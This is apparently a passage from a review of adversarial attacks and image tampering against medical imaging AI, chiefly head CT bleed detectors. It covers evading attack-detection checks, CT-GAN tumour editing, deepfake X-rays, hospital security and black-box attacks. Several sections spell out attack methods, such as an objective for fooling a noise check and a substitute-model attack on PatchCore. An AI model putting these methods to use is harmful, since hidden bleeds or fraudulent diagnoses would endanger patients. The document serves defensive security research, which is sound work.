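Hosseini and colleagues also tried the more obvious approach of averaging the attack over noisy copies of the image. At one noise level the check still caught 48.8% of these attacks with 5% false alarms, and at another it caught 88.2%. A developer who tested only this attack might have concluded that the check was robust. Training a new check on the successful attacks did not help for long either. It caught 62.7% of them, but only 1.7% once the attacker adapted again. After 25 rounds of retraining, it caught 2.9%.

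Randomized smoothing, the certified method described earlier, guarantees protection only against perturbations below a certain length. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.03 and 99.99% of noisy copies of the clean image get the same diagnosis, no perturbation shorter than 0.03 × 3.72 ≈ 0.11 can change the majority diagnosis. Changing every pixel of a 224 × 224 image by 0.01, the largest change in most of the attacks that Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska ran, gives a perturbation of length 2.24, about 20 times as long. Perturbations longer than 0.11 might still fail, but the guarantee does not cover them.

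The claim would be straightforward to test. Let p be the classifier's probability of disease. To hide disease, the attacker would look for the δ within the budget that minimises

p(x + δ) + λ · |p(x + δ) − average over η of p(x + δ + η)|.

The first term makes the image look healthy, the second keeps the prediction stable when the check adds noise, and λ sets the balance between them. The attacker would draw fresh noise at every step and use the whole budget instead of stopping when the answer changes. If this failed, the next attempt should copy the outputs of healthy images, as Hosseini's team did.

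Studies should report the share of diseased images that get past both the classifier and the check, with the threshold set beforehand on other images. Ideally, an outside team would run the attack. Tramèr and colleagues broke 13 defences, and although the developers had run their own adaptive tests on nearly all of them, those tests were too weak.

### False alarms when attacks are rare

Even if attackers never adapted, false alarms would limit what a check could do. Nobody knows how often attackers alter scans, but suppose it happens to one scan in 100,000, and that a check catches every attack and wrongly flags 1% of clean scans. Among 100,000 scans there would be one real attack and

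99,999 × 0.01 ≈ 1,000

false alarms, so only about one alarm in 1,000 would be genuine. A hospital that does 100 head CTs a day would get a false alarm every day and a real attack roughly every three years. At the 3.0% false-alarm rate of the noise check, the ratio would be about 3,000 to one.

For half of its alarms to be genuine, the check could wrongly flag only about one clean scan in 100,000. To show with 95% confidence that the false alarm rate is that low, a developer would need to run the check on about 300,000 clean scans without a single false alarm. The RSNA dataset contains less than a tenth of that number of exams.

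How much false alarms matter depends on how the hospital responds to an alarm. It could not run a security investigation every day, and staff would soon stop taking the alarms seriously. If an alarm only means that a radiologist reads the scan without the software's result, a false alarm rate of 1% adds very little work. This response would suit software that clears normal scans without a human reader, since the check would send 1% of those scans back to a person. It would help less with worklist software, because a radiologist reads every scan anyway and a hidden bleed does harm by delaying that reading.

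### Checks for anomaly detectors

Most of this evidence concerns supervised classifiers, and not all of it applies to anomaly detectors. A network trained to recognise attacked images takes only the image as input, so developers could retrain it on attacks against an anomaly detector. Krakover, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP*, describe a check that uses no information about the model under attack. It compares an image with ten descriptions, such as "An image with corrupted pixels", and needs only 200 clean images to learn the normal range of similarities. They tested it on everyday photographs and pictures of road surfaces, so its value for CT is unknown.

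The noise check would be harder to adapt. An anomaly detector has no predicted class that could change, so the check would have to compare anomaly scores before and after adding noise. Noise probably raises the score of any scan. Undoing an attack that hides a bleed would also raise the score, so the check might struggle to tell the attacked scan from an ordinary one with noise added. Undoing a false-alarm attack would lower the score, but the rise from the noise itself could cancel that out.

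The amount of noise also depends on the display window. In the 80 HU brain window, 3% noise is 2.4 HU, similar to the scanner's own noise. For a detector with an input range of −1,000 to 1,000 HU, 3% noise is 60 HU, enough to obscure a small bleed.

No one appears to have published a test of a separate attack check on an anomaly detector for head CT. The closest experiment tested Khan and Krawczyk's defence for photographs of industrial parts. This defence also scores altered copies of each image, but uses them to correct the anomaly score instead of raising an alarm. An informed attacker reduced its performance much less than that of the feature checks, though its performance was lower to begin with.

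## The view that hospital security matters more than the model

To fool a detector in a hospital, an attacker must first get an altered scan into the hospital's systems. On this view, anyone who can do that has easier ways to cause harm than computing an invisible perturbation, so hospitals should protect scans before they protect the model. Levy and colleagues reached a similar conclusion after breaking five defences for medical imaging models.

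A hiding attack affects only the software's result. As far as is publicly known, a radiologist still reads every head CT and could see the bleed even if the software classified the scan as normal. Someone who can change files in the PACS could instead erase the bleed from the image, swap the scan for another patient's, or delete it. Erasing the bleed misleads both the radiologist and the software, and the attacker does not need to know anything about the software.

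Adversarial training cannot help if an attacker has replaced the bleed with healthy-looking tissue before the scan reaches the detector. The image then looks normal, so a low anomaly score is correct.

### Adding and removing tumours in CT

Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019), in *CT-GAN*, tested this kind of image tampering on lung scans. Their software cuts a small block out of a scan, blanks its centre and uses a generative adversarial network to fill the gap so that it fits the surrounding anatomy. One network, trained on nodules at least 10 mm wide, fills the gap with a nodule. Another, trained on harmless specks under 3 mm, fills it with healthy-looking tissue. Each edit affects well under 0.1% of the scan but can change those voxels drastically, whereas an adversarial perturbation changes nearly every voxel slightly.

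Three radiologists read 80 complete scans without knowing that the team had altered 60 of them. They then read 20 more after the team told them about the tampering. The team also ran the first 80 scans through lung cancer software that had won a million-dollar competition in 2017.

| Altered scans that produced the wrong diagnosis | Cancer added | Cancer removed |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists, unaware | 99% | 94% |
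| Radiologists, warned | 60% | 87% |
| Lung cancer software | 30 of 30 | 26 of 30 |

Some of these numbers are uncertain. The paper's patient counts give 81 wrong readings out of 90 for removed cancers, or 90%, and elsewhere it reports the two results for warned readers as 70% and 90%. Those readers saw five scans of each altered kind, so each percentage is based on only 15 readings. Mirsky and colleagues also write that the tampering fooled the software completely, although the software still found cancer in four of the 30 scans from which they had tried to remove it. These problems don't change the main result that the tampering nearly always fooled readers who did not expect it.

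Warning the radiologists helped them more with added tumours than with removed ones, which makes sense because they can examine a suspicious nodule but have nothing to examine where a nodule used to be. One radiologist learned to recognise a pattern that gave away several of the added nodules. The warned radiologists also mistook some genuine nodules for fakes and had little confidence in their answers, so the team doubts that radiologists would report most tampering even if they suspected it.

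The study also shows that tampering takes some skill. When the researchers simply pasted real tumours into ten healthy scans, a radiologist identified all ten as fakes because the pasted tissue cut across airways and its noise did not match. The paper contrasts this with the near-perfect success of its own method, but the comparison is unfair because this radiologist knew that some scans were fake, while the near-perfect result came from readers who did not know.

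Nobody appears to have run the same experiment with bleeds on head CT. The team showed that its method can add tumours to head MRI scans, but it did not test whether those images fooled anyone. Removing a large bleed would probably be harder than removing a nodule of 10 to 16 mm, because the bleed also pushes the surrounding brain out of place.

### Fabricated X-rays

By 2025 people could create a convincing X-ray with a consumer chatbot. RSNA's *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026) describes a study, published that March in the journal *Radiology*, in which 17 radiologists from six countries looked at 264 X-rays, half of them fake. ChatGPT made the fakes in the first set, 154 images of several parts of the body, and a specialised generator called RoentGen made those in the second, 110 chest X-rays.

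The researchers did not at first tell the radiologists the study's purpose. After the radiologists had rated and diagnosed the first set, the team asked whether they had noticed anything unusual, and 41% said that some images were AI-generated. *AI-generated X-rays stump radiologists* (Blum, 2026) reports that this was seven of the 17 readers. The other ten had looked at 77 fakes without identifying them as fake.

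Once the team had told them about the fakes, the radiologists classified 75% of the first set correctly (95% confidence interval 68% to 81%), where guessing would give 50%. Individual results ranged from just under 60% to 92%, and experience made no difference. The average on the second set was 70%, with no clear difference between the two sets (Tordjman, 2026). GPT-4o, which had made the first set of fakes, classified that set with 85% accuracy, somewhat better than the average radiologist. GPT-4o is now an old model, and newer generators may leave fewer clues.

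The study's main lesson for hospitals is that they can't rely on radiologists to catch fakes. If the errors fell evenly on real and fabricated images, a radiologist warned about fakes would reject about a quarter of genuine X-rays, which would be unworkable for any department. But the experiment does not measure how easily a fake would get through in practice. A fabricated X-ray does not show the patient's own anatomy, so a radiologist could compare it with earlier images of that patient. Altering a real scan, as Mirsky's team did, preserves most of the anatomy and leaves far fewer differences to find.

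### Who would want to alter a scan

The best-known account of motives comes from *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, by Samuel Finlayson and colleagues. They expected insurers and regulators to demand that software confirm a diagnosis, and set out who would then gain from misleading it:

- A doctor paid for each procedure could perturb images of harmless moles so that an insurer's software approves surgery.
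- A company testing a cancer drug could perturb chest scans so that software measures a better response.
- An insurer could perturb photographs of diseased eyes so that fewer patients qualify for an operation it must cover.

All three scenarios are hypothetical, but the financial incentives are real. Finlayson and colleagues cite an estimate that medical fraud cost the United States up to $272 billion in 2011, and a median revenue of $1.67 billion per cancer drug within four years of approval.

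Mirsky and colleagues suggest that an attacker might fake a cancer to drive a politician out of a race, sabotage a rival's research, or hide a disease so that the patient dies. An extortionist could alter a few scans and demand payment to reveal which ones. The example closest to head CT is insurance fraud, in which a claimant stages an accident and adds a small brain bleed to their own scan.

These motives call for different methods. Someone who wants to harm a patient would do better to change what the image shows, since a perturbation leaves the bleed visible to the radiologist. A perturbation is more useful to a fraudster. In Finlayson's scenarios, the software decides on a payment and a person may audit the image later, so the image has to mislead the software but look genuine to the auditor. Software could catch a swapped image by comparing it with the patient's earlier ones, because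 an X-ray or retinal photograph can be nearly as distinctive as a fingerprint. A perturbed image would pass this check because it still shows the right patient.

The claim that attackers have simpler options is weakest for fraud by people and companies that handle the images legitimately, such as doctors, drug companies and insurers, because they do not need to break into a hospital network. Firewalls and passwords would not stop them, but a digital signature added at the scanner might, if whoever relies on the image checked it.

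### The record of real cases

There appears to be no public record of a criminal altering a patient's scan, visibly or invisibly, to deceive a doctor or a program. Po-Hao Chen, who chairs the security committee of the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine (SIIM), says in Healthcare in Europe's *Radiology vs. ransomware* (2026) that nobody has published data on successful attacks against radiology departments specifically. He also says such attacks have increased exponentially since 2000, a claim that is hard to support without that data.

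UPMC, a health system and insurer in Pennsylvania, has so far reported no significant number of fraud attempts using AI, according to Recently Heard's *AI-powered Healthcare Fraud Has Insurers On Their Toes*. Highmark, another insurer in the state, is nevertheless adding a tool that looks for anomalies in the pixels of medical images.

A case from Beijing shows how little technology a fraudster needs. Global Times' *Beijing police bust fraud gang that made member undergo 20 CT scans* reports that police arrested 16 people in 2026 over more than 20 staged traffic accidents. One gang member, who had a real tailbone injury, allegedly posed as the supposed victims and had more than 20 CT scans in three months, which helped the gang collect over 300,000 yuan (about $44,600) from six insurers. Every image was genuine, so neither a robust model nor a digital signature would have caught the fraud.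 An insurer's anti-fraud system flagged the claims because too many of them looked alike.

The lack of known tampering cases is only weak evidence that tampering does not happen. If an attacker erased a bleed from a scan and nobody had a reference copy, it would look like an ordinary missed diagnosis. Still, if such attacks were common, some would probably have surfaced in an investigation or a confession, so they are most likely rare.

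### How closed are clinical systems?

Some researchers go further and consider adversarial attacks a minor problem in practice. Heckel, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Deep learning for accelerated and robust MRI reconstruction*, write that such attacks are generally not a major concern for clinical MRI, because the systems are typically closed and require a password. They say this in one sentence and give no evidence. Their paper is also about software that turns an MRI scanner's raw measurements into an image. Fewer people and machines can access those measurements than can access a finished head CT, which is sent to the PACS, to workstations and sometimes to an outside company's servers.

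The evidence from hospital networks gives little reason for confidence in passwords. In their 2019 paper, Mirsky and colleagues counted 1,849 medical image servers and 842 PACS servers that anyone could find on the open internet. With one hospital's permission, they also tested its radiology network and intercepted scans on their way from the scanner to the PACS. The images travelled in readable form even over a connection that was supposed to be encrypted, and so did the passwords of more than 27 staff members. The PACS software's supplier, which had over 2,000 installations, told the team that its customers did not encrypt this traffic because doing so was "not common practice".

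Criminals also regularly break into healthcare networks. Healthcare in Europe cites FBI figures of 460 ransomware attacks and 182 data breaches at US healthcare organisations in 2025, more than in any other critical sector. Those intruders wanted money or data, and the figures include no altered scans. But an intruder who can lock a hospital's files can often change them too.

A related objection is that nobody has shown how an attack on a model would be carried out. Dong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis*, take the attacks seriously but concede that it is hard to imagine anyone putting them into practice, because diagnostic systems are complex and rarely updated. But slow updates may help the attacker. Finlayson and colleagues expect weaknesses in medical software to last for years, and note that in 2013 most US hospitals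 still used a 1978 list of disease codes.

The Israeli network test partly answers the objection by showing that an intruder could intercept scans in a working hospital. But no one appears to have taken a scan from a hospital network, added an invisible perturbation and shown that it fooled the hospital's own detector. The attacker would need a perturbation that works on software whose internals the manufacturer keeps secret, and would often need it within minutes, before a doctor reads the emergency scan. Tampering has to meet the same deadline, but it does not depend on the detector. The sceptics' objection is therefore stronger when applied to invisible perturbations than to altered scans in general.

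### What each protection does

Encryption in transit scrambles a scan while it travels between two machines. If the connection is properly configured, the machines also confirm each other's identity and reject data altered on the way. This would have stopped the interception in the Israeli hospital, but it does not protect a scan stored on the scanner, the PACS or a radiologist's computer.

A digital signature protects the scan for longer. The scanner first computes a hash, a short number H(x) that depends on every bit of the scan x. It then combines the hash with a private key that never leaves the machine:

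s = Sign(private key, H(x))

The signature s travels with the scan. Anyone who receives a scan x′ can compute H(x′) and use the scanner's public key to check whether s matches it. If somebody has changed even one voxel by one Hounsfield unit, the hash will be different and the check will fail. The attacker can compute a new hash but cannot sign it without the private key.

A signature catches tampering and perturbations of any size equally well. Unlike the attack checks in the previous section, it does not depend on whether a scan looks suspicious, so an unusual brain cannot set off a false alarm. It also avoids the loss of detector accuracy that adversarial training often causes.

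Signature checks can raise false alarms when a scan is handled normally. Lossy compression, resizing and removing the patient's name all change the file, so a signature that covers the changed data no longer matches. A hospital would have to keep the original file, or have every program that rewrites a scan check the old signature and add its own. The detector should also check the signature immediately before it analyses the scan, because a check on arrival at the PACS cannot reveal a change made later in storage.

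A signature only proves that the file has not changed since the scanner signed it. An attacker who controls the scanner can have it sign any image. Finlayson and colleagues describe a simpler attack on eye photographs, in which a doctor sticks a specially designed patch on the camera lens. Any hash or signature made when the photograph is taken then confirms the misleading image as authentic. CT has no lens to cover, so the main worry there is a compromised scanner or a technician who scans the wrong person.

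Network separation makes it harder for an attacker to reach the scanner and the PACS. Stempniak's *Group asks radiologists to help address cybersecurity concerns* summarises a draft guide from a US cybersecurity centre, which recommends dividing the network into zones and allowing only the traffic each zone needs. The guide also advises hospitals to require more than a password at login, limit manufacturers' remote access to equipment, and watch for unusual behaviour.

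| Protection | What it stops or reveals | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption in transit | Reading or changing a scan between two machines | Changes on the scanner, the PACS or a workstation |
| Signature made at the scanner | Any later change to the signed data, if the recipient checks | A compromised scanner, a stolen key, the wrong patient, a deleted scan |
| Network separation | Spread from an infected office computer to the PACS | People and machines already inside the imaging zone |
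| Access control | Logins by people without valid credentials | An insider who misuses a valid account |
| Access logs | Who opened or changed a scan, after the event | The change itself, and anything done by someone who can edit the logs |

Insiders are the hardest attackers to stop. According to a 2018 report cited by Mirsky and colleagues, people inside the organisation were responsible for 56% of cyberattacks on healthcare. Encryption and network zones do little against a PACS administrator, who needs broad access to do the job. A signature is more useful, provided the administrator cannot obtain the scanner's key or switch off the checks. Logs also help if the hospital stores a copy the administrator cannot change.

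Watermarks are an alternative to signatures. They hide a signal in the pixels, and tampering destroys that signal. Mirsky's team found no medical products that used watermarks and warned that the added noise might interfere with diagnosis. Anomaly detectors would be a particular concern because a watermark slightly changes the whole image, and developers would have to test whether it alters the anomaly score.

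### The ACR and SIIM guidelines

In August 2025, the American College of Radiology (ACR) and SIIM endorsed joint cybersecurity guidelines that replace a 2019 document. Four of the authors presented the guidelines at SIIM's 2026 annual meeting. According to AuntMinnie's *White paper endorsed by ACR, SIIM stresses cybersecurity*, the authors, led by Chen, warn that informatics systems, including AI, "can boost efficiency but also create weak points".

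Much of the advice is standard for any large organisation. Hospitals should encrypt and back up data, use firewalls, install security updates promptly, close unused ports and allow only approved programs to run. The guidelines also cover physical security, including controlled access, fire protection and backup power. SIIM adds network segmentation and vendor oversight, and describes checklists that help department heads find weak points in equipment, cloud services and AI software.

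Radiology Business' *5 takeaways from new ACR, Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine cybersecurity* describes recommendations that give as much weight to people as to technology. Regular training is central to them, on the view that most successful threats exploit human behaviour. They also include response teams at every practice and rehearsals for working through an outage.

These recommendations deal mainly with ransomware, data theft and long outages, which fits the record of real incidents. Neither AuntMinnie's account nor SIIM's own summary mentions scanner signatures or altered images. A hospital that followed the advice would be much harder to break into, but it might still be unable to prove that a particular head CT is the one its scanner took.

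### Unsigned scans and scans from elsewhere

The main practical objection to relying on signatures is that hospitals hardly use them. The DICOM standard, which defines the file format for medical images, already has a place for a signature, and some PACS suppliers offered the feature in 2019, but Mirsky and colleagues had never seen it in use. Practice may have changed since, but the fabricated X-ray study still recommended signatures at capture in 2026, which suggests that they are far from routine.

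Manufacturers would have to act before most hospitals could. In Diagnostic Imaging's *Avoiding hacked DICOM images*, the radiologist Benoît Desjardins, later a co-author of the ACR and SIIM guidelines, asks manufacturers to sign images at the source, have every receiving system check the signature, and warn the user if it is missing or invalid. The warning matters because an attacker who cannot forge a signature can delete it. However, a scan with no signature will not look suspicious if most genuine scans are also unsigned.

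A hospital can start without waiting for others, however. Once all its own scanners sign their images, it can treat any unsigned file labeled as coming from one of them as a fault to investigate. Older scanners that cannot sign could send their images to a signing device next to them, leaving only the short link between the two unprotected.

Scans from other hospitals are harder to verify. Patients with a bleed or stroke often transfer from a smaller hospital, and their CT may arrive over a network link, on a disc or on a USB drive. The receiving hospital can check a scan's signature only if it has a trustworthy record of which public key belongs to which scanner at the other hospital. A valid signature shows only that the file has not changed since it was signed, so the receiving hospital still has to trust the other hospital's scanner and staff. In Healthcare in Europe, the neuroradiologist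 Reza Forghani advises against loading discs and USB drives into a hospital's systems without a rigorous check. Such a check can find malicious software but cannot show whether someone altered the image before copying it.

Repeating every outside scan would take time and expose patients to more radiation. A hospital could instead let the detector analyse unsigned outside scans but never let it clear one or lower its priority without a radiologist. That would limit the damage from an invisible perturbation, though not from an erased bleed. If staff suspect tampering, they can compare the scan with earlier images of the patient, as Desjardins and colleagues advise in Radiology Business. An earlier scan can reveal that the new one belongs to a different patient, but it cannot show whether a new bleed has been erased, so in an urgent case it would be safest to scan the patient again.

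## Whether attacks work without inside knowledge of the model

Nearly all the worst results so far, including PatchCore's fall from 98.5% to about 1% on Head-CT, came from attackers who could read the detector's parameters. Manufacturers normally keep these secret, so an attacker targeting a hospital's software would probably have to use a black-box attack, which doesn't require them. Such attacks do work on medical images, but they usually do less damage, need larger changes to the image or take many attempts.

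An attacker without the parameters has three main options:

- In a transfer attack, the attacker computes a perturbation on a substitute model and hopes that it also fools the target.
- In a query attack, the attacker sends altered images to the target again and again and keeps the changes that move its answer the right way.
- A universal perturbation is one fixed pattern that works on many scans, so the attacker can add it to a new scan without further calculation.

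### Substitute models

A perturbation transfers well if the substitute and the target respond to the same patterns in an image. In *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems*, Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues (2020) examined two causes of this similarity that earlier research had overlooked: shared pretraining and similar training data. They attacked classifiers of eye, radiology and pathology images. Some classifiers started from public networks trained on ImageNet photographs, and others from random parameters.

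One experiment simulated an attack on a developer with a small private dataset. The attacker trained the substitute model on a larger dataset that shared no images with the developer's. The attack could change each pixel by up to 0.02 of the intensity range (about 5/255), which the researchers could barely see on the radiology images. The table shows the target model's AUROC, averaged over PGD and a one-step attack.

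| Starting point of both networks | Attack | Eye | Radiology | Pathology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | None | 88% | 69% | 79% |
| ImageNet | From a substitute of the same design | 13% | 58% | 73% |
| ImageNet | From a substitute of a different design | 45% | 62% | 75% |
| Random | None | 61% | 64% | 81% |
| Random | From a substitute of the same design | 60% | 63% | 78% |
| Random | From a substitute of a different design | 60% | 63% | 79% |

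Shared pretraining made the eye classifier very easy to attack, even when the attack was built on a substitute network of a different design. The radiology classifier lost 11 points at most. Attacks barely affected the networks that began with random parameters, but the eye classifier among them was too inaccurate to be useful. With more training data, such networks lost up to 35% of their performance. Pathology was an exception, because pretraining made attacks transfer less well with the larger training sets.

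Bortsova and colleagues also found that attacks transferred much less effectively when the two networks were trained on different data. They advise developers not to rely only on standard networks and public datasets, and not to publish design details, though they acknowledge that this may reduce accuracy.

Attackers have since found ways to make perturbations transfer between very different models. In April 2026, Ghosh, Baidya and colleagues published *When Background Matters*, which describes an attack on image-text models that write a diagnosis. They used four public versions of CLIP as substitutes for the target models, then tested the attack on six other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which newer models have since replaced. The attack changes only areas away from the suspected disease and draws the model's attention towards them. In one example, a model that had described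 a possible tumour on a brain MRI called the altered scan normal.

A language model graded how badly each altered image misled the diagnosis, on a scale up to 1. For the open model Qwen2.5-VL, the average grade was 0.43 when pixel values could change by up to 4/255 of their range, 0.57 at 8/255 and 0.74 at 16/255. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, it was 0.33, 0.34 and 0.48 at the same limits. Transferred attacks therefore needed large pixel changes to work well, though the grades do not measure the share of patients who would get a wrong diagnosis. In the brain window, 16/255 is 5 HU, about as much as an early stroke darkens the tissue.

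The method might also work poorly on head CT. If the altered areas lay in the air around the head, raising a black pixel by 16 grey levels in the brain window would require changing its stored value from −1,000 to about 5 HU. A radiologist who switched to a wider window, as they do to look at bone, would see grey squares beside the skull. Software that removes everything outside the head would remove the squares too.

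### Five hundred queries

Dietrich and McShannon (2026), in *Adversarial robustness of deep learning-based thyroid nodule segmentation in ultrasound*, tested how much an attacker can do with a limited number of attempts. Their target was a network that outlines thyroid nodules. For each of 31 test images, the attacker could submit 500 altered versions and saw only the outline that came back. The researchers measured its quality with the Dice score,

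Dice = 2 × (area shared by both outlines) / (sum of the two areas),

which is 1 for a perfect match with the radiologist's outline and 0 for no overlap.

They designed two attacks for ultrasound and compared them with SimBA, a general method that changes one pixel at a time.

| Attack, 500 queries | Mean Dice score | Largest pixel change, share of intensity range |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.76 | – |
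| Speckle-like noise near the nodule's edge | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| Altered texture frequencies | 0.65 | 0.09 |
| SimBA | 0.75 | 0.05 |

The noise attack did serious damage, but it had two advantages that a real attacker might lack. Its largest pixel change was more than 30 times the 2/255 limit used in the head CT tests. It also used the radiologist's outline to determine which changes worked. Dietrich and McShannon therefore describe their experiment as a worst-case stress test.

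Simple preprocessing undid part of the damage. A slight blur followed by a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood, raised the Dice score from 0.47 to 0.57. This recovered about 36% of the loss and barely reduced performance on clean images. Two methods that averaged predictions over randomly altered copies of each image recovered 28% and 29%. None of the three clearly helped against the frequency attack, though 31 images were too few to rule out a small benefit. The attacks were not adapted to the preprocessing, so an attacker who knew about it could probably do better.

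SimBA failed mostly because 500 queries were too few. It needs one or two queries for each pixel it tries, so 500 queries reach fewer than 1% of the pixels in a 256 × 256 image. The size of the perturbations implies that it retained changes to only about 34 pixels per image. Covering all 50,176 pixels of a 224 × 224 image would take about 75,000 queries for the weighted-sum score used earlier. Attacks that change many pixels at once need far fewer queries.

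### Plausible image processing as an attack

An attacker can also search through ordinary processing settings, which involves far fewer choices than changing individual pixels. *CoDA* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, March 2026) combines uneven shading, changes to the display window and contrast, and loss of detail from resizing and compression. It tries many settings for each image and keeps the combination that most damages the model's answer. The altered image must stay above a set structural similarity to the original, where 1 means identical.

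The tests covered four medical image-text models, using 100 diseased and 100 healthy images of each type. The table shows accuracy before and after the attack with a minimum similarity of 0.9.

| Model | Brain MRI | Chest X-ray | Abdominal CT |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioMed-CLIP | 81.5% → 56.5% | 64.0% → 45.5% | 57.5% → 29.0% |
| UniMed-CLIP | 65.0% → 48.0% | 58.5% → 48.5% | 54.0% → 15.5% |
| BMC-CLIP | 78.5% → 59.5% | 50.5% → 38.0% | 54.0% → 44.5% |
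| Rad-CLIP | 93.0% → 71.5% | 85.5% → 33.5% | 50.0% → 44.0% |

The results are most convincing for Rad-CLIP on MRI and X-ray, because that model worked well before the attack. On CT, all four models performed close to chance even before the attack, so the attack did not break a working CT classifier. The CT scans also showed abdominal injuries rather than brains.

When Chen and colleagues allowed a similarity as low as 0.8, changes to window and contrast alone cut BioMed-CLIP's accuracy on brain MRI from 81.5% to 57.0%. Shading alone cut it to 75.5%, and resizing and compression alone to 76.5%. In head CT, a change in display settings could affect a model that receives ready-made pictures, but not software that reads the stored Hounsfield values and applies its own fixed window.

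The search relied on the models' numerical similarity scores, which a hospital product may not show. It also looked for the worst combination for each image, so routine processing would not necessarily cause errors this often.

### Black-box attacks on anomaly detectors

The most direct evidence on anomaly detectors is in an appendix to *RODEO*. Mirzaei and colleagues ran SimBA and PGD against the same ten detectors and let SimBA see the anomaly score after each change. These are the results on Head-CT for the six detectors with the highest clean AUROC:

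| Detector | Clean | Black-box (SimBA) | White-box (PGD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCore | 98.5% | 80.7% | 1.3% |
| RODEO | 87.3% | 85.6% | 68.6% |
| EXOE | 82.4% | 44.6% | 0.1% |
| Transformaly | 78.1% | 65.0% | 5.8% |
| PrincipaLS, the defence by Lo's team | 68.9% | 54.3% | 26.8% |
| APAE, a reconstruction detector with a defence | 68.1% | 45.2% | 6.4% |

Inside knowledge makes attacks much more effective, but SimBA, a black-box attack, still lowered the score of EXOE, the image-text detector, by almost 38 points, leaving it worse than guessing. SimBA did more damage to some detectors on BrainMRI, where MSAD fell from 99.9% on clean images to 64.2%.

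Many bleeds could still go undetected at an AUROC of 80.7%. In the bell-curve model, with false alarms on 5% of normal scans, PatchCore would miss about 8% of abnormal scans before the attack. It would miss about 66% if the black-box attack only hid abnormalities, and about 31% if half of the attack's effect was to cause false alarms instead.

Mirzaei and colleagues do not report the number of queries, so nobody can judge whether a real attacker could make that many. SimBA hardly affected the ultrasound network in 500 queries, and its much greater success here suggests that it was allowed more. The anomaly score also helped, because almost every change to the image alters the score, while an outline or a yes-or-no flag usually stays the same. An attacker who sees only a flag could start from a normal scan that passes and gradually change it towards the scan with the bleed for as long as the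 flag stays off, but this tends to take many more queries.

RODEO lost only 1.7 points under SimBA. PGD did more damage than SimBA to all ten detectors, which is also reassuring. If a query attack had done more damage than PGD, it would probably have meant that a detector's gradients were misleading and that the white-box test had overstated its robustness.

The same comparison would be useful for PatchGuard, given the doubts about whether its white-box test aimed at the right target. Nafez and colleagues list SimBA among their attacks but report no result for it. Their AutoAttack test includes a black-box attack, Square Attack, but they report only the combined result.

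### When half the detector is public

Many anomaly detectors are built on public networks, so part of the model is already available to outsiders. PatchCore, Transformaly and MSAD start from pretrained networks, and EXOE uses CLIP. Nafez and colleagues found that GeneralAD depended so heavily on the public DINO network that they could not find a robust replacement for DINO that preserved the detector's accuracy.

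If a hospital used PatchCore with an unmodified public network, an attacker could download the same network. The attacker would lack only the memory bank of normal features, and could build a similar one from public head CTs. To hide a bleed, the attacker could then run PGD on the PatchCore score computed with the downloaded network and the substitute bank, without ever querying the hospital's software.

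This attack would be much closer to a white-box attack than SimBA is, so PatchCore's 80.7% probably understates the danger from someone who knows or guesses which network it uses. The added danger depends on how closely the attacker's memory bank matches the hospital's. Developers could make the attack harder by training the network further on private scans, but Bortsova's results suggest that starting from the same pretrained network can still help an attacker.

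Training a detector from scratch prevents attackers from downloading a large part of it, although they could still train a substitute on similar data. Detectors trained this way can still be accurate. PatchGuard's detector starts with random parameters and reached 97.3% on clean Head-CT images, using a public network only to place its artificial lesions.

### One pattern for many scans

With a good substitute, an attacker could also prepare a universal perturbation. The attacker would collect scans with bleeds and look for the single δ within the budget that minimises

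average over scans x of S(x + δ),

where S is the substitute's anomaly score. Once this is done, altering a new scan takes a single addition. That would help an attacker meet the short deadline of an emergency scan.

If the anomaly score were a weighted sum of pixel values, a single perturbation pattern would work as well as one made for each scan, because the best change to each pixel depends only on its weight, which is the same for every scan. In a real network the gradient changes from scan to scan, so a fixed pattern should be weaker. It would also be weaker if patients' heads lay at different angles, unless the software first aligned every scan to a template.

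Neither Mirzaei and colleagues nor Nafez and colleagues report results for a universal perturbation on Head-CT, so its effect on these detectors is unknown. Reusing one pattern across scans would also increase the attacker's risk of detection, because anyone who recovered the pattern from one altered scan could search for it in others.

### A test on a working product

A black-box attack on a head CT tool that hospitals already use, at the threshold they use, would best settle the question. The testers would take original CT files with bleeds that the tool flags and count how many are no longer flagged after the attack. They would change stored values in whole Hounsfield units and see only what a user sees, usually just whether there is an alert. A comparison with random noise of the same size would show how many flags disappear only because those scans were close to the threshold.

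The number of queries would have to be realistic for the attacker's route to the model. In a hospital that does 100 head CTs a day, 500 queries through the PACS would equal five days of scans and set off many unexplained alerts. Someone with an account on a cloud service might send 500 in an afternoon, unless the company limited uploads. The test should therefore include a transfer attack with no queries, an attack with a few dozen, and one with several hundred.

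The test would also need to include enough bleeds to give a useful result. If an attack hid none of 300 bleeds, its true success rate would probably be below 1%. That result would apply only to the product and attacks tested. The head CT products described earlier are supervised classifiers, so an anomaly detector would need its own test.

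## What a missed bleed or a false alarm would do in the clinic

Even a successful attack on a hospital's own software harms patients only if it changes what the staff do. A radiologist still reads the scan, so the harm depends on how long the scan waits to be read and how much the software's score influences the radiologist.

### A detector on an emergency worklist

The best evidence on delay comes from Lee, Jeong and colleagues (2022), in *Emergency triage of brain computed tomography via anomaly detection*. They trained a generative network on normal head CTs from 34,085 people, which they found by having software search the radiology reports of 197,038 scans for signs of disease or surgery. The network redraws each slice of a new scan as the closest normal slice it can produce. The detector measures the difference R between the two versions, leaving out areas that differ by less than 5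 HU, and adds up the results over as many as 32 slices:

score = Σ (Rᵢ − μᵢ) / σᵢ

Here μᵢ and σᵢ are the average and standard deviation of R for slice i in 1,000 normal scans.

No one appears to have attacked this detector. Because of the 5 HU cut-off, a change of 1 HU would have little direct effect on the score, so an attacker would have to make the network redraw the slice differently. But because the detector adds up the slice scores, an attacker could offset part of a bleed's effect by lowering the scores of healthy slices. This would not work on a detector that flags a scan for its single worst slice.

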